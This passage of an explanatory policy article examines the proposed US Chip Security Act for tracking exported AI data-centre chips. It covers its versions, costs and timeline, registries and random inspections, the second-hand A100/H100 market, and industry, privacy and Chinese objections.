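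| Version | Time limit | What an exported chip would need | Reports to BIS about suspected diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | location verification | required |
| August 2025 | 1 year | a mechanism that permits location verification | required |
| March 2026 | 1 year | any mechanism that can reliably detect illegal diversion | required |
| June 2026 | 1 year | the same, in line with a study by Commerce | optional |

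The June text would let Commerce choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region or company. They include on-site audits, delay-based checks, and regular statements that all the chips are accounted for. Those statements would have to come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. A chip could therefore satisfy the law without sending a location signal.

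The duty would apply when someone exports or reexports a covered chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. It would cover chips under the main export-control categories for AI, but only those designed or marketed for data centres, such as the A100, the H100 and the weaker A40. It would exclude every chip inside the United States. It would also exclude the RTX 4090, even though that gaming card is powerful enough to fall under the export controls.

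If the bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to propose regulations by about September 2027 and finish them by that December. The regulations would have to specify who is responsible for each chip. NVIDIA is the obvious candidate for new chips, since the bill does not direct Commerce to assign responsibility to companies that only fabricate them. A second study, due two years after enactment, would consider stronger mechanisms. Rehman points out that these might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

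The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the work to cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031 and to require ten more employees at BIS, which would increase the bureau's staff by about 2%. They could write the rules and process licence applications but not inspect many data centres, so the system would depend heavily on automatic checks and companies' own reports.

### The bill in December 2026

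Congressional leaders plan to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the plan needed. The final text was due within days, so the wording could still differ from the June version.

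Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. A third, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

Support had grown after the revelations about Megaspeed and Jensen Huang. The Speaker of the House described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Tim Scott had not publicly backed the bills before December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

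### Registries, resale notices and inspections

A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. To keep it accurate, sellers would have to report each sale, much as drivers do when they sell a car. If buyers also had to confirm the purchase, a missing confirmation would alert officials to a lost chip or a false name. The June text allows Commerce to keep a record of exported chips and their current users, and to demand the information it needs from anyone involved in selling or distributing them. Rehman argues that Commerce should be required to keep this record.

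A registry alone is only as reliable as the people who report to it, but it makes inspections much more efficient. Suppose a company has 2,000 servers on the list and has secretly sent 10% of them to China. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. The chance that all of the first 29 are there is about

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047,

so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At two minutes per server, that takes about an hour. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 servers, which takes ten hours. Counting every server, as Super Micro's auditors did at Company-1, would take about a week and a half.

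The inspector must choose the serial numbers and arrive at short notice. The bill mentions "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that a company could prepare for visits at regular intervals. Commerce could require random visits in its regulations, but foreign governments would have to agree to them. The inspector also needs a complete list, because a random sample of reported servers will not reveal those that no seller has reported.

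Inspections work at sites without an internet connection, where a delay-based check is impossible, and on older chips that cannot sign a message. *The Chip Security Act*, a set of arguments from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites offline sites as a reason to allow audits.

### The second-hand market

Cloud companies, universities and businesses often sell their old servers to brokers and refurbishers, who test the parts and find new buyers. Lenders may also sell hardware they take from borrowers who default. Miners mostly sell their gaming cards through consumer websites, where owners can sell directly to one another.

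NVIDIA makes the A100 and H100 as plug-in cards and as modules. The modules need a special board, so they usually stay together in servers with four or eight GPUs. A card fits into an ordinary server and is easy to sell by itself. A broker can split a rack of cards among dozens of buyers, each of whom would need a separate entry in a registry.

Nobody publishes a count of second-hand sales, and the second-hand market for H100s is probably still small compared with what it will become. CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, and Amazon depreciates some of its own over five. The first A100s, from 2020, are now reaching that age, and most H100s will reach it in 2028 or 2029. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA expected to ship about 550,000 H100s that year. If the owners eventually sold a tenth of those, 55,000 chips would enter the second-hand market, almost eight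 times as many as Hao Global agreed to buy in the Houston smuggling case.

Chips can keep working after these accounting periods end. CoreWeave has found new customers for older A100s, and an H100 rented continuously at Vast.ai's advertised price of $1.65 an hour still brings in about $14,500 a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $600 a year before cooling. An owner with steady customers has a good reason to keep such a chip, so the H100s on sale today may come mainly from companies that need cash, have lost a tenant or want the space and power for newer chips.

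Public price data are also limited. The 400 A100s in the Tampa smuggling case cost at most about $9,700 each, but they may have been new, and smuggled chips can sell at a premium. The November rule on remote access has brought thousands of nearly new B300s onto the market. Unlike A100s, B300s are recent enough to support NVIDIA's signed reports.

Export rules still apply to a chip after each resale, because they depend on its design and computing power, not its age. The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 apply to a used A100, assuming the seller knows of no prohibited user or use.

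| Sale | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Texas to Ohio | no |
| Texas to Germany | normally no |
| one Malaysian company to another | yes |
| Germany to China | yes, and BIS would normally refuse |

The Chip Security Act would not change these licensing rules, but it would require a security mechanism for all of these sales except the one from Texas to Ohio. A smuggler can buy chips inside the United States, as Hao Global did, and chips that are never lawfully exported might never receive the mechanism unless NVIDIA installs it on every chip it makes.

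### A new server, a used A100 and a mining card

The table compares the methods on three kinds of hardware: a server with Blackwell chips that goes to a neocloud in Malaysia, an A100 that goes through a broker to a small company there, and a mining card (an RTX 3090).

| Method | New Blackwell server | Used A100 | Old RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed location check | works while the server is online | probably impossible | outside the bill |
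| Registry and resale notices | can begin at the factory | can begin with the next reported sale | outside the bill |
| Random inspection | works if officials have the serial numbers | works, but expensive for a few cards | not worth the cost |

The Blackwell server is the easiest to track. NVIDIA knows the chip's identity when it leaves the factory, the chip can sign its replies, and the neocloud needs NVIDIA's goodwill. An inspector could visit if the checks failed. Well-resourced adversaries might still fake a chip's location, as Voltgrid News mentions, so relying on these checks alone would be unwise.

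The used A100 probably could not give a trustworthy signed reply even before the broker buys it. NVIDIA describes the later H100 as its first GPU with confidential computing, the security feature that lets a chip prove its identity to an outsider. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a firmware update could in principle make chips already abroad traceable. That may be possible for H100s, but the owner would have to install the update.

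An A100 bought from a broker would need an audit or a statement from a trusted company. CBO uses an average BIS pay of $240,000 a year, so three working days of an inspector's time would cost about $2,800, plus travel. That is negligible for a hall with 2,000 A100s but out of proportion for one card worth less than $10,000. A resale notice would be the cheapest option for small sales. It would not stop a dishonest broker, but officials would know who last reported owning the card.

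If the A100 were already in Malaysia and its owner kept it, the security requirement would not apply, because nothing would be exported or transferred. The June text does allow Commerce to verify the location and ownership of chips already abroad, but officials would need to find them, perhaps from old sales records.

The RTX 3090 would fall outside the bill because NVIDIA sold it for gaming. The bill would cover a few mining cards, such as HIVE's A40s, which are data-centre chips. Exporting them would require a mechanism, although they are as unlikely as the A100 to support signed checks. Tracking millions of gaming cards would be very expensive, and most of them would be in gaming PCs.

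These gaps matter less for large-scale training as newer hardware replaces the old, although untracked A100s would still be useful for running finished models.

### Security, privacy and lost sales

NVIDIA has campaigned against tracking mandates with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A location check needs software that communicates with an outside server, and a flaw in that software could give hackers a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the June text does not go that far. Under it, nothing in the law may "be construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch or seriously weaken a chip's security, which does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. The stronger reply is that the check needs very little access, since the chip only has to sign a random number.

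*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) supports the bill, and a version of the article in the Washington Examiner argues that a delay-based check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. That answers part of the privacy objection. A registry of users is more intrusive because it could reveal a company's customers or the size of its next project, and a leak would help competitors and thieves. Commerce could limit the damage by recording only each chip's owner and country, but the registry would then be little help to an inspector trying to find the building where a chip is kept.

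The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA also now requires foreign neoclouds to use location software, which makes it hard to argue that tracking its newest chips is infeasible.

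Foreign customers might buy from someone else to avoid being tracked. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. Tracking could also help sales, because Commerce would have to consider looser export rules for chips that carry a security mechanism. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules had added time-consuming compliance work for honest buyers there, but that it was too early to tell whether business would slow. His company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

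China has objected to both the trade restrictions and the idea of tracking. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A year later, Beijing condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence act as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Distrust of American chips could reduce NVIDIA's remaining sales in China, which came to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. That distrust would do less to discourage smuggling, because buyers of smuggled NVIDIA chips already accept considerable trouble and expense to get them.
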